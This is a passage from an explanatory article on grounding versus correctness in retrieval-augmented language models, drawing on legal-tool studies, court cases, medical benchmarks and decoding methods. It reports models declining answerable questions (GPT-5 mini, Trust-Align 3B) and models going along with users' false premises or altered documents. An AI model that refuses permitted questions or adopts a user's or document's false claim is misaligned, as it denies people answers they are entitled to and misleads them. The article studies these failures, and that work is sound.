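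The grounding scores are not comparable with CK scores, because one ungrounded claim makes a whole answer fail. If an answer has 20 claims and each has an independent 98% chance of being grounded, the chance that all 20 are grounded is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. A model with a CK score of 98 could therefore have a grounding score of about 67%.

The judges also make many mistakes. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues compared them with human ratings of 320 answers, and the published rates imply these counts:

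| Judge | Ungrounded answers wrongly accepted | Grounded answers wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35 of 68 | 42 of 252 |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 68 | 69 of 252 |

The judges' verdicts matched people's on 76% and 72% of the answers. Accepting every answer would have matched on 79%, but would have caught no ungrounded answers. The judges are too inaccurate to rank the models that scored between 69% and 70%. The 33-point gap between GPT-5 and o3 is probably real, unless o3's writing style makes the judges much more likely to reject its answers.

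A low recall score can result from declining to answer as well as from not knowing the answer. GPT-5 mini declined to answer 68% of the questions and got about half of the others right. It ranks seventh instead of fourteenth when models are scored only on the questions they attempted, although the ones it attempted were probably easier for it.

Neither test measures how often a model's grounded statements are false, because the grounding test does not check whether the documents are true and the recall test does not use documents. To fill in the four-way table for a model, annotators would have to check every statement against both the document and an outside source. Cao and colleagues' annotators looked up only the details that the article did not support, so their counts don't show how many supported details were false.

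### Which property should come first

The main argument for grounding is that people can check for it using what they already have. Often no outside source exists for the facts in question, such as a patient's allergies or a company's refund policy. Commey suggests that a team building a chatbot on a knowledge base should define "accurate" as a set of conditions it can test. The retrieved documents must support every factual claim, dates and numbers must match, and the chatbot must decline to answer when the documents are insufficient.

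Running such tests before release can also reveal that a seemingly harmless change has damaged a system. Commey tested Qwen 2.5 7B on 30 tasks that required it to answer from documents and cite them. It passed the checks on 26 tasks, but on only 9 after Commey added a set of general-purpose rules to the user's prompt.

Grounding also makes errors easier to fix. If a grounded statement is wrong, the mistake is in the document, and correcting the document should correct later answers that follow it. An ordinary user has no comparable way to correct an error in the model's memory.

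The argument for correctness is that people ask questions to find out what is true. *AdversaRiskQA* (Szelestey, Snelders and colleagues, 2026) tested models with 400 questions about health, finance and law, each of which began with a confident false claim introduced with words such as "As we know". A model passed if a reader of its answer would realise that the claim was false. Qwen3-Next 80B had the highest average, 94.7%, excluding empty and meaningless answers, and GPT-5 also did well.

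The false claim is part of the context, so ranking models by CK score on these questions would favor the ones that went along with the user's mistake. The high scores may not carry over to false documents, though. Luo and colleagues found that recent models mostly adopted a wrong answer when it appeared in an encyclopedia-style article.

Correctness is harder to measure because evaluators have to decide what is true. Szelestey and colleagues took their health facts from a collection of fact-checked claims and most of their legal facts from accepted answers on Law Stack Exchange, a public question-and-answer site, though they note that the truth of a legal statement can depend on the jurisdiction. FActScore relies on Wikipedia. In practice, a test of correctness usually checks whether an answer is grounded in a source that the evaluator trusts more than the supplied document.

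For questions without documents, correctness is the only sensible main target. When a system has documents, grounding is the better target for routine checks, but only if someone has established that the documents are more reliable than the model's additions. To test this, a team could draw 100 grounded statements and 100 additions at random from its system's answers and ask experts to check them against the best available sources. If 95 of the grounded statements and 80 of the additions were correct, the margins of error would be about 4 and 8 percentage points, small enough to show that more grounding should help. If only 60 of the grounded statements were correct, the team would need to fix its documents before asking the model to follow them more closely.

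## Source errors in legal research and medicine

An invented court case, a real case that a later court overruled, and an inaccurate medical web page can all lead someone to act on a false answer. They differ in how easily a reader can detect them and in who is harmed if nobody does.

### How Magesh and colleagues graded legal answers

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested three research tools sold to lawyers: Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI from Thomson Reuters. All three use RAG, and LexisNexis had advertised its legal citations as "hallucination-free".

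The researchers registered 202 questions before the test, so they could not choose questions after seeing which ones the tools got wrong. Eighty were general legal questions, some from bar exam practice papers. The answers to 70 depended on place or time, 30 questions asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. One of the false-premise questions asked for a case showing that a pedestrian can be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would otherwise fall on solar panels.

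Graders with legal training read every answer. They first judged whether it was correct, and a single false statement was enough to fail it. If an answer was correct, they then judged its citations. The paper illustrates the grades with the question of whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage:

| Answer | Grade | Overall label |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, citing *Obergefell v. Hodges* | Correct and grounded | Accurate |
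| Yes, citing nothing | Correct but ungrounded | Incomplete |
| Yes, citing *Miranda v. Arizona* | Correct but misgrounded | Hallucinated |
| No | Incorrect | Hallucinated |
| The tool declines to answer | Refusal | Incomplete |

*Obergefell* established the right in 2015, while *Miranda* is about police questioning.

"Grounded" has a stricter meaning here than in computer science, because the cited source must be law that governs the question. An answer that accurately repeats a retrieved case from the wrong state is misgrounded, even though it would be grounded by the usual definition.

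These were the results:

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | About 17% |

Ask Practical Law AI, Westlaw and Lexis+ AI all hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without documents. Ask Practical Law AI's low rate is misleading, though, because most of its answers were incomplete. When incomplete answers are excluded, its hallucination rate is nearly 50%, compared with 44% for Westlaw and 21% for Lexis+ AI.

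Westlaw's answers were also longer, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gave them more chances to include an error. If both tools had made errors at the same rate per word, Lexis+ AI's 21% would correspond to about 31% for Westlaw. Length could therefore explain a little under half of the gap.

A fourth evaluator, who had not seen the original labels, regraded 48 answers and agreed with 85.4% of the labels. That is good agreement for legal work, but not high enough to give much weight to differences of a few percentage points between tools.

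### Real documents and wrong law

In a trial run not counted in these rates, Lexis+ AI answered a question about abortion law with the "undue burden" standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. Instead of *Casey*, the tool cited a later case, *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, which describes the old standard. No court had overturned *Reynolds*, and the tool's citation list marked it with a positive symbol.

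A lawyer who clicked on the link would find a real case that seems to support the answer. The answer is probably grounded in the usual sense, but it is wrong, like the figure of 165 aircraft that came from a typing error. *Reynolds*, however, accurately described the law at the time, and the law has since changed.

In the bankruptcy example, Westlaw's tool generated a claim that a paragraph in Rule 4007 of the Federal Rules of Bankruptcy Procedure makes certain deadlines jurisdictional, meaning that a court has no power to hear a late filing. The rule has no such paragraph. Magesh and colleagues list this as a fabrication, but they also report that the claim seems to come from a 1996 court decision that the tool had retrieved. A 2004 Supreme Court ruling, *Kontrick v. Ryan*, probably invalidates that decision on this point.

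So the tool seems to have taken an outdated claim from one document and attributed it to a more authoritative one. Splitting the sentence into atomic statements would separate the two mistakes. If the 1996 decision describes the deadlines as jurisdictional, that statement is contextual, though probably false. The statement that Rule 4007 contains such a paragraph is parametric, unless the decision makes the same mistake.

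Other errors came from misreading. In a case about the online game *Second Life*, Westlaw's tool reported that the court had recognised players' intellectual property, when in fact the game's maker had announced that it would do so. Lexis+ AI described a rule about searching vehicles as good law and cited *People v. Lopez*, which had overturned it.

The researchers compared each hallucinated answer with the list of documents the tool had retrieved and identified one or more likely causes.

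| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool did not find the most relevant sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| The tool used a source that did not apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| The tool reasoned wrongly | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| The tool went along with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

These are informed guesses, since the researchers could not see which passages each model received. Still, they suggest the tools need different remedies. Comparing an answer with the retrieved documents could catch many of Westlaw's reasoning errors, but it would miss an accurate summary of a case that does not apply, which was a more common problem for Lexis+ AI.

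A missing citation does not show that a statement came from the model's memory. Westlaw's tool once added an exception to a rule about courts of equity without citing a source. The same wording appeared in a Missouri decision among the search results, but the state's supreme court had overruled that decision on this issue. Magesh and colleagues consider this behaviour dangerous because uncited statements may be the most likely to be false.

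### The vendors' objections

Both companies disputed the findings. The legal technology site LawSites reported in 2024 that the first version of the study compared Lexis+ AI with Ask Practical Law AI, which draws only on a collection of how-to guides and articles. Thomson Reuters said this product was not meant for researching primary law and that Westlaw's tool was the right one to test.

The comparison was unfair, but Thomson Reuters had turned down three requests for access to the Westlaw tool and granted it only after the first version of the study came out. When tested, the Westlaw tool gave accurate answers about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI, but it also hallucinated about twice as often.

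LexisNexis objected that the study defined hallucination too broadly, and said its own analysis found a much lower rate. It stood by its promise about "linked" citations, which users can click to open the source. That promise can be true of the *Reynolds* citation, because the case exists and the link works, but a lawyer who relied on the answer would still give a client the wrong legal standard. The objection is about the word "hallucination", and counting each kind of error separately would answer it better than narrowing the definition.

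Two other limits matter more. Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose difficult questions, so their rates do not estimate those in everyday use. The products have also changed. LexisNexis released a new version in late April 2024, just after its tool was tested. In LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026), a legal commentator advises caution about applying the study to current tools. The article also reports that Thomson Reuters found a lower rate in internal tests, and quotes a critic who points out that the vendors have not published their data.

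### A later comparison with lawyers

A newer evaluation by the testing company Vals AI, *VLAIR* (2025), tested three specialised legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), ChatGPT and a control group of lawyers on 200 questions about US law. Accuracy made up half of the overall score, and an answer counted as accurate only if it contained no incorrect elements.

LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that all four AI products outscored the lawyers and finished within four points of one another. In its own announcement, Alexi gives its accuracy as 80% and the lawyers' as 71%, and claims to be 8% more likely than ChatGPT to cite valid primary law. If so, the specialised product's advantage may lie more in its sources than in its conclusions.

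The lawyers' score shows that legal research done without AI also contains errors. But *AI Tools Surpass Lawyers in Legal Research Accuracy, Vals Report Finds* notes that the AI products still had trouble with questions that covered several jurisdictions or asked for specific citations. The results also do not update the figures for Lexis+ AI and Westlaw, because the comparison leaves out the market leaders, as Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* points out.

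### What a bad brief cost a defendant

*United States v. Farris*, a Sixth Circuit case from April 2026, involves one of the missing products. The federal appeals court examined two briefs filed for John Farris, who was appealing a sentence lengthened for a leadership role in drug trafficking. His court-appointed lawyer had asked a staff member to upload documents to CoCounsel, Westlaw's AI platform, and create a first draft, which the lawyer then worked on for six hours. The judges became suspicious partly because the file was called "CoCounsel Skill Results".

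Every source the judges questioned was real, but three quotations did not appear in the sources cited, and the judges could not find similar wording anywhere else. The briefs also misstated the decisions in two earlier cases. They claimed that the court had reversed a similar sentence increase in *United States v. Washington*, when the court had upheld it.

The lawyer admitted that AI had produced the false quotations and that he had not checked the draft properly. The Sixth Circuit refused to pay him for the appeal, removed him from the case and referred him for possible discipline. Farris, who could not afford a lawyer, had to wait for a new lawyer to start the briefs again. The court wrote that citing real authorities did not excuse the lawyer, and it cited Magesh and colleagues on the risks of tools from trusted providers.

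The opinion does not explain how CoCounsel produced the quotations. The tool might have had the cited cases in its context and misquoted them, or might never have retrieved them. Under the behavioural definition, the quotations are parametric either way because the cited texts do not contain them.

The Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog's *Sixth Circuit Sanctions Attorneys for Fake Citations* describes another 2026 case, *Whiting v. City of Athens*, in which two Tennessee lawyers made several kinds of citation error. They submitted more than 24 fake citations, and they also cited sources that lacked the quoted words or did not support their claims.

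These errors take different amounts of work to detect. An invented case can be found by searching a legal database, and an invented quotation by searching the cited case. Thomson Reuters (2025) reported that its automatic checker found all the faulty quotations in a California brief written partly with a public language model. Catching a misstated ruling requires reading the case, and catching overruled law also requires knowing what later courts decided.

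A firm could estimate its total loss from the frequency *r* of each kind of error, the share *d* that its checks catch, and the harm *h* that each remaining error does:

$$L = \sum_k r_k (1 - d_k) h_k$$

Suppose a law firm checks 1,000 citations, of which 20 are to invented cases and 10 are to overruled ones. If it catches 95% of the invented cases but only 40% of the overruled ones, one invented case and six overruled ones will reach the court. The overruled cases will then do more harm in total, unless an invented case does at least six times as much harm as an overruled one. Magesh and colleagues make the same point without numbers, warning that subtle errors may be more dangerous than invented cases.

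### When someone alters the law in the context

In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) compared law with medicine to study whether models can tell when a text in their context is wrong. For law, they generated 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how one European Union act affects another, for example by repealing it or extending its validity. For medicine, they used MedQA, an existing set of exam questions.

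Each model answered without documents, then with accurate documents, and then with altered ones. The altered documents had details changed, such as the date a law took effect or a patient's test results, to suggest a wrong answer without stating it. The prompt allowed the models to disregard misleading material. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Law: none | Law: accurate | Law: altered | Medicine: none | Medicine: accurate | Medicine: altered |
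|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B | 43.7 | 79.8 | 17.7 | 64.1 | 67.1 | 11.0 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 50.1 | 86.1 | 20.3 | 67.3 | 68.1 | 18.9 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 46.7 | 68.0 | 31.8 | 62.6 | 63.7 | 11.9 |
| Mistral-3 14B | 53.4 | 87.3 | 19.5 | 67.6 | 68.8 | 13.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 53.9 | 88.4 | 13.7 | 80.7 | 82.9 | 51.5 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6 | 92.5 | 13.4 | 84.1 | 86.4 | 54.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5 | 97.5 | 14.0 | 86.9 | 89.7 | 18.8 |

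Accurate documents helped far more in law than in medicine, perhaps partly because few models will have memorised how two obscure EU regulations interact, while medical exam topics are common in training data.

Altered documents greatly reduced accuracy in both fields. On the legal questions, six of the seven models scored below the 25% expected from guessing because they followed the altered text to a wrong answer. A lawyer who received a regulation with a subtly changed date might well make the same mistake, but can compare it with the official version.

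Molfetta and colleagues conclude that models defer to false authority more in law than in medicine, and that larger models are worse. Their table only partly supports this. With altered documents, four of the seven models scored lower in medicine than in law. Compared with their scores without documents, five of the seven lost more points in medicine. The two GPT-OSS models fit the paper's account best, since they kept more than half of their medical answers right but fewer than 14% of their legal ones.

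The effect of model size is also unclear. The larger Qwen model resisted altered documents slightly better than the smaller one, while the two GPT-OSS models resisted them about equally well in law. Llama resisted them best in law but also gained least from accurate documents, so it may simply have relied less on the context.

### The Air Canada refund

Customers usually have less reason than lawyers to check an answer. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares while booking a flight after a grandmother's death. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot suggested that Moffatt could apply for the reduced fare retroactively. Air Canada staff later explained that the airline did not allow this.

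The chatbot had also linked to the airline's bereavement policy, and DWW's *BC Tribunal Finds Air Canada Liable for Inaccurate Advice* notes that the page contradicted the chatbot's advice. Out-Law News reports that Air Canada admitted the chatbot's wording was "misleading" but argued that the link had given Moffatt the correct information.

The tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, decided that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make sure its chatbot was accurate. It awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, according to CTV News' *Air Canada's chatbot gave a B.C. man the wrong information*. That was the difference between the fares he had paid and the bereavement fare.

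The decision does not establish where the false answer came from, although people often cite the case as an example of AI hallucination. *A Word of Caution*, a commentary by the law firm McMillan, notes that it is unclear whether the chatbot used AI at all. OpenAI released ChatGPT only at the end of that November, so Air Canada's chatbot may have been using a script that was wrong or out of date. If it was a language model, it could have misread the policy or answered without it.

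Where the false answer came from made no difference to the airline's liability, but an engineer trying to prevent another would need to identify the source to decide whether to correct a script, fix the retrieval or change the model.

### Wrong documents about health

Online health information often contains naturally occurring errors. *HealthContradict* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, 2025) pairs web pages that give opposite answers to yes-or-no health questions, such as whether mobile phones can cause cancer. Experts determined the correct answers from scientific evidence. The dataset has 920 pairs but only 81 distinct questions.

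The team gave models no document, the correct one, the wrong one, or both. The table below shows the percentage of correct answers. Two of the models, Meditron3-8B and Meditron3-Qwen2.5-7B, are biomedical versions of the general models listed above them.

| Model | No document | Correct document | Wrong document | Both, correct one first | Both, wrong one first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77.9 | 70.0 | 37.8 | 59.6 | 54.4 |
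| Meditron3-8B | 82.4 | 91.1 | 60.8 | 79.6 | 79.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.3 | 76.7 | 54.7 | 66.0 | 68.5 |
| Meditron3-Qwen2.5-7B | 83.8 | 87.6 | 41.5 | 70.2 | 63.2 |
| GPT-4o | 77.5 | 97.5 | 64.5 | 94.5 | 81.1 |

Wrong documents lowered Llama's score by 40 points and that of its biomedical version, Meditron3-8B, by about 22. On the question about mobile phones, both models correctly answered "no" without a document. When given a page that claimed the opposite, Llama switched to "yes" with a probability of 0.87, while Meditron3-8B still answered "no" with a probability of 0.59. The two models are only about three points apart on MedQA, so exam scores would not have predicted this difference.

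Zhang, Bornet and colleagues conclude that biomedical training helps models use correct documents and resist wrong ones. The evidence for the first claim is good, since both Meditron models did better with correct documents than the models they came from. The second is doubtful, because wrong documents lowered the score of Meditron3-Qwen2.5-7B by 42 points but that of the general Qwen model by only 29. The researchers suggest that training to follow instructions may explain why one biomedical model resisted wrong documents better than the other.

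These prompts are also an odd way to measure "resistance", because they included an instruction to answer from the document. A model that repeated the wrong page was following that instruction. The scores may therefore exaggerate how often a model would repeat the same page if the prompt allowed it to disagree.

There are other reasons to interpret the scores cautiously. The right answer is "no" in 73.5% of the pairs, so a program that always answered "no" would come close to the score Llama got without documents. Llama also did worse with correct documents than with none, which suggests that the documents, which average 2,347 words, lowered its accuracy in general and not only when they were wrong. The same questions recur, so the 920 results are not independent, although the paper's significance tests treat them as independent.

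GPT-4o did best with documents, but its accuracy depended on their order. When it received both pages, it was 94.5% accurate with the correct one first and 81.1% accurate with the wrong one first. A patient could therefore get a different answer if the search system ranked the same two pages differently.

### Medical citations from memory

Documents can mislead a model, but citing research from memory can also be unreliable. In *MedCite*, Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025) asked three models to answer biomedical questions and add references from memory, without searching. Llama-3-8B and UltraMedical, a medical model, could not follow the instructions reliably. Only a small share of their references existed, and the rest were wrong, invented or badly formatted.

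GPT-4o's references were consistently well formatted, but all of them dated from before 2018. A well-formatted reference can still be invented or fail to support the claim, and the researchers did not score the references because they could not open the articles automatically. Even if every reference was genuine, a doctor relying on them would have missed years of later trials and safety warnings.

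Wang and colleagues then let the models answer without references and used software to search PubMed, a database of biomedical research, for three documents related to each statement. They measured the share of statements that the documents fully supported and the share of documents that gave at least partial support.

| Model | Statements with full support | Documents with at least partial support |
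|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 60.9% | 53.9% |
| UltraMedical | 52.5% | 62.3% |
| GPT-4o | 79.7% | 81.0% |

These references are real and readers can check them, which is a clear improvement. But they are post-rationalised by design. If a model described an outdated treatment from parametric knowledge, the statement could receive a reference to an equally outdated paper and count as fully supported. About a fifth of GPT-4o's statements lacked full support, which readers may not expect when they see a reference after every sentence.

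### Correct documents that do not settle the question

Medical documents can also fail to help even when they contain the right answer. In *KScope*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked nine models each question 100 times, using 20 different wordings, to find out whether a model has one stable answer, switches between several or guesses.

A single answer cannot show this, and neither can a general measure of uncertainty. Suppose a model chooses among three options with probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1. Another chooses with probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Both distributions have an entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, of about 1.37 bits. Yet the first model is torn between two answers, while the second has a clear favourite. KScope uses a series of statistical tests to sort the results into five groups:

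- one stable answer, which is right
- several competing answers, including the right one
- no preference among the options
- several competing answers, all wrong
- one stable answer, which is wrong

Two of the four datasets were medical. Hemonc contains questions about whether one cancer treatment worked better than another in a clinical study, and PubMedQA contains questions about medical research. Every document the models received contained evidence for the right answer.

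The documents increased the share of stable, correct answers for every model and dataset, but the increase was smallest for Hemonc. They also slightly increased the share of cases in Hemonc where the right answer competed with a wrong one, and slightly increased guessing in PubMedQA. Both medical datasets had fewer stable, correct answers than the general ones, with or without documents.

Stable wrong answers were the hardest to correct. Shortening the document while keeping its key content helped in the other four groups but not in this one. Adding details about the document's source and telling the model to trust the document over its memory worked better. This is useful when the document is right, but the same instruction could make a model more likely to accept a false web page like those in HealthContradict. Xiao and colleagues did not test wrong documents.

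### How sources differ in law and medicine

In law, a document can make a statement true. A filing deadline is 60 days because a valid rule sets it, and it changes if the legislature changes the rule. A legal answer therefore has to identify a source with authority over the question. An answer that gives the correct deadline but cites *Miranda* for it is defective even if following it would not harm a client, because a lawyer can't use it to persuade a court.

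Other documents can often settle a conflict between legal sources, because higher courts bind lower ones and later decisions can overrule earlier ones. Westlaw's tool once generated a claim that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed the US Supreme Court on a question of federal law, which is impossible. A system with reliable records of each decision's court, date, jurisdiction and later history could reject such a claim without judging whether either decision was wise.

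A medical document can only report evidence. A guideline that recommends a drug does not make the drug safe, and no court of appeal can settle which of two conflicting health pages is correct. Human biology changes slowly, but doctors' knowledge of it changes much faster, so a reference from before 2018 may support a recommendation that later trials have overturned. Molfetta and colleagues nonetheless describe medical knowledge as mostly stable.

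A medical document can also be accurate and up to date but wrong for the patient. A leaflet may correctly recommend ibuprofen for back pain, and a model may repeat the advice exactly, but following it could be dangerous for a woman taking warfarin. The mistake is in applying the leaflet to her, and a reader can find it only by checking her medical record.

Magesh and colleagues' scheme could work for medicine if graders, after checking whether the document supports the statement, also asked whether current evidence supports the document and whether its advice suits the patient. Clinicians could then rate the harm each failure might cause, so that a missing reference for a harmless fact would count less than a well-referenced recommendation of the wrong drug.

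## Whether a high-stakes system should answer only from its documents

Suppose a hospital uses a language model to summarise patients' records. If the model may use only the record, it can't warn that a woman on warfarin should avoid ibuprofen, unless the hospital also supplies a document on drug interactions. If the model may also use what it learned in training, it can give the warning, but it can also add to the summary a stomach bleed she never had. Researchers have proposed three policies for such systems.

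### The three policies

The first policy confines the system to its documents. A doctor can then check every statement against a text the hospital has, and the hospital can update the answers by replacing a document. Under this policy, a chatbot should decline to answer when its documents are insufficient, as Commey advises. Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) go further in *Knowledgeless Language Models* and build models that store few facts.

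The second policy lets stored knowledge correct a bad document or fill a gap in it. In May 2024 Google's search engine advised people to put glue in pizza sauce and to eat one rock a day. Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, point out that both answers were faithful to retrieved pages, a forum joke and a satirical article. A system that could overrule its documents might have avoided both errors. For this reason, the Astute RAG system (2025) draws on the model's memory first. Huang and colleagues (2025) adjusted how much models relied on a document according to the models' confidence in their own answers.

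Under the third policy, the system can use both sources but labels them, so that the reader can see a conflict and decide. An early version, Neeman and colleagues' DisentQA, gives separate contextual and parametric answers. Pham Van and Tran's system has the model write what the context contains, what it would say itself and how the two relate before answering. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026) have models list the numbers of the lines that support each answer.

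### How far a prompt can confine a model

The easiest way to apply the first policy is to ask for it in the prompt. In 2025 Tao and colleagues tried six prompts on Llama 3.2 90B, each with 50 statements of context, and computed the CK scores.

| Instruction | English | Spanish | Danish |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the request | 70.45 | 70.22 | 69.33 |
| Use only the context | 75.86 | 75.86 | 76.67 |
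| Draw evenly on all of the context | 61.54 | 70.21 | 64.00 |
| Use only the context and draw evenly on it | 78.72 | 78.95 | 77.50 |
| Think step by step | 73.10 | 74.05 | 75.22 |
| Step by step, with both other instructions | 75.10 | 78.28 | 76.91 |

(The paper prints the same label on both step-by-step rows. The lower scores presumably belong to the plain version.)

The best prompt forbade outside information and raised the English score by about 8 points, but a fifth of the statements were still classified as outside the context. Either the model did not follow the instruction or the classifier rejected statements that the context does support, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two. In the 2024 test, a similar instruction removed almost all the outside material.

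Step-by-step prompting also raised the score, but its shorter answers included less of the context than those from any other prompt. Tao and colleagues suggest that the reasoning used up much of the token limit.

They also tried the best prompt on summaries of 232 meetings and 25 collections of tweets. It raised the CK scores and also raised an entailment-based measure of similarity to human-written summaries, from 23 to 28 for meetings and from 34 to 44 for tweets. Measures of shared wording hardly changed. A language model graded the summaries slightly lower on relevance for meetings and slightly higher for tweets. All the summaries had a limit of five sentences, so the gains probably don't come from writing less. The instruction seems to do little harm to the quality of summaries.

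### The cost when there are no facts

*The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (Canedo, 2026) reports a much larger drop in performance. Canedo tested six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 125 questions with facts from Wikidata. The strict prompt told them to answer "using only the provided facts". Answers were scored by F1, which measures how well their words match the correct answer, from 0 to 1. When Canedo replaced the facts with a notice that none were available, the models averaged 0.035 under the strict prompt. With no facts and a plain request to answer as well as they could, they scored 0.299.

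Canedo limits this result to cases where the model is given no facts, partly because a working system normally retrieves something and partly because an earlier version of the study made a faulty comparison. It compared models given both facts and the strict prompt with models given neither, and facts appeared to harm answers to questions that needed three or four steps of reasoning. When both groups had the strict prompt, facts helped with questions of up to three steps and the result for four steps was inconclusive, so Canedo retracted the original finding.

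It remains unknown how much the instruction worsens answers when the facts are right. The strict prompt also required a fixed answer format, which the scoring software could parse more easily than free text. The strict prompt lowered F1 by 0.045 under one method of parsing the answers and raised it by 0.039 under another.

The drop to 0.035 may also look worse than it is, because F1 gives no credit for declining to answer. A hospital should want the system to decline when someone asks about a patient's allergies and the record is missing, but declining would be unhelpful for a general question such as whether warfarin slows clotting.

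### Training a model to rely on its context

Developers can also build the first policy into a model. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, trained two versions of each of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, one on examples that came with relevant passages and one on examples without them. When both versions received passages in testing, the one trained with passages scored 5.5 points higher on average across 11 sets of questions.

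One of those sets pairs questions with passages that contradict what the model learned in training, and counts the passage's answer as correct. Training with context raised Llama 3.1's score on this set from 60.7% to 72.3%. This is an improvement if the passage is a revised guideline, but would be dangerous if it were a false web page like those in HealthContradict. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed the context was reliable.

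The models trained with context did worse when they had to answer from memory, without a passage. An even mix of training with and without context gave the best balance in a single model. Keeping two models and choosing between them did slightly better, averaging 56.7 against 55.6 for the mixed model. But the choice depended only on whether a passage was present, so a bad passage would still go to the model more likely to follow it.

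Cohen and colleagues intervened earlier, in the text from which a model first learns language, by replacing the names of people, places and other entities with labels such as PERSON184. This prevented the model from connecting most facts with names. When someone asks a question, software also replaces the names in the question and the documents with labels, then restores the names in the answer. As intended, these models recalled almost nothing without documents.

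With passages from a Wikipedia search, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained this way answered 44.9% of Natural Questions correctly, compared with 35.7% for a matched model trained on the original text. It also declined to answer more often, 19% of the time compared with 11%. However, the largest model in the study had only 3 billion parameters, and the software missed about 13% of the names. In medicine, drug names would be a further difficulty. A model can learn doses that later go out of date if developers leave the names in, but replacing them would also prevent it from learning that warfarin interacts with ibuprofen, so it would need a document for that.

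### When the documents are not enough

A system confined to its documents has to recognise when they lack the answer. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested this with questions about the video game *Minecraft*. The 27 models could search wiki pages from before April 2025 and were also allowed to use their own knowledge. Of the 1,000 questions, 700 could be answered from those pages, and 300 were about features that the wiki documented only later.

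One question was how many armour points copper horse armour provides. The answer is 4, but the old pages list only leather, iron, gold and diamond armour. Gemma 4 31B correctly replied that the context did not contain the answer. Qwen3 32B replied that copper horse armour was not a recognised item and so would provide 0 points. A medical system that made the same mistake might tell a doctor that a newly approved drug does not exist.

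Without any search, the models declined to answer an average of 17.1% of the unanswerable questions. One search raised this to 56.4%. Letting the models request up to two more searches lowered it to 46.4%, while accuracy on the answerable questions rose by less than one point. In one case, GPT-OSS 120B correctly declined to answer a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube. After searching again, it answered from a passage about Magma Cubes.

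Larger and newer models were not significantly better at declining. *Abstain-R1* (2026) also reports that this ability does not come automatically with size or standard training, and that training for it helps. But such training can also make a model decline too many answerable questions. In Thakur and colleagues' tests, Trust-Align 3B, which developers had trained to answer only from documents, declined 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, against 35.7% for the model it came from. It attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones.

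This trade-off is not inevitable. Gemma 4 31B declined 83.3% of the unanswerable questions and attempted 95.7% of the answerable ones, although it may have had an advantage because Thakur and colleagues used it to screen the questions. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), however, many models gave plausible answers without evidence, while others declined despite having enough. *MARO* (2026) cites a similar result from RefusalBench.

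Some refusals happen because the search failed. Banerjee and colleagues found that, for questions that needed several facts from news articles, the top ten search results contained at least one of the facts 82% of the time but all of them only 19% of the time. On questions about research papers, models declined 24% to 40% of the answerable questions when they received search results and 13% to 18% when they received the full papers. A hospital that adopts the first policy should therefore supply a patient's whole record when it fits into the context.

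### Context-aware decoding

Developers who can read a model's token probabilities can shift the balance between the sources without retraining. The best-known method is context-aware decoding, which Shi and colleagues introduced in 2024. It runs the model with and without the documents and favours the words that the documents made more likely. If *x* is the question, *c* the context and *y* a possible next token, the method gives *y* the score

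$$(1+\alpha)\log p(y \mid c, x) - \alpha \log p(y \mid x)$$

and then converts the scores back into probabilities. The number α sets the strength. At 0 the model answers as usual, and higher values favour the context more. At −1 the formula gives the model's answer without the documents.

Take the document with the typing error, which says that Boeing built 165 of its 717s when the true figure is 156. For simplicity, treat each number as one token. Suppose that without the document the model gives 156 a probability of 0.8 and 165 a probability of 0.2, and that with the document both stand at 0.5. With α = 1, the new probabilities are proportional to the square of the probability with the document, divided by the probability without it:

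| Answer | Without document | With document | Calculation | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 156 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5² / 0.8 = 0.3125 | 0.2 |
| 165 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5² / 0.2 = 1.25 | 0.8 |

The method has turned a tie into a strong preference for the document's incorrect figure. The same calculation would have improved the answer if the document had been right and the model's memory wrong.

Pham Van and Tran measured both effects. For each question they prepared several sets of facts, including a correct set and one that led to a wrong answer. In 267 cases, the facts were wrong but Llama-3.1-8B could answer correctly without them. With an ordinary prompt, the model answered 19.9% of these wrongly. Context-aware decoding raised this to 47.9%, and AdaCAD, a variant that sets α automatically, raised it to 69.7%. Most of the new errors were in cases where the model had previously refused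 to answer. But when the facts were correct, AdaCAD did better than any other method they tested.

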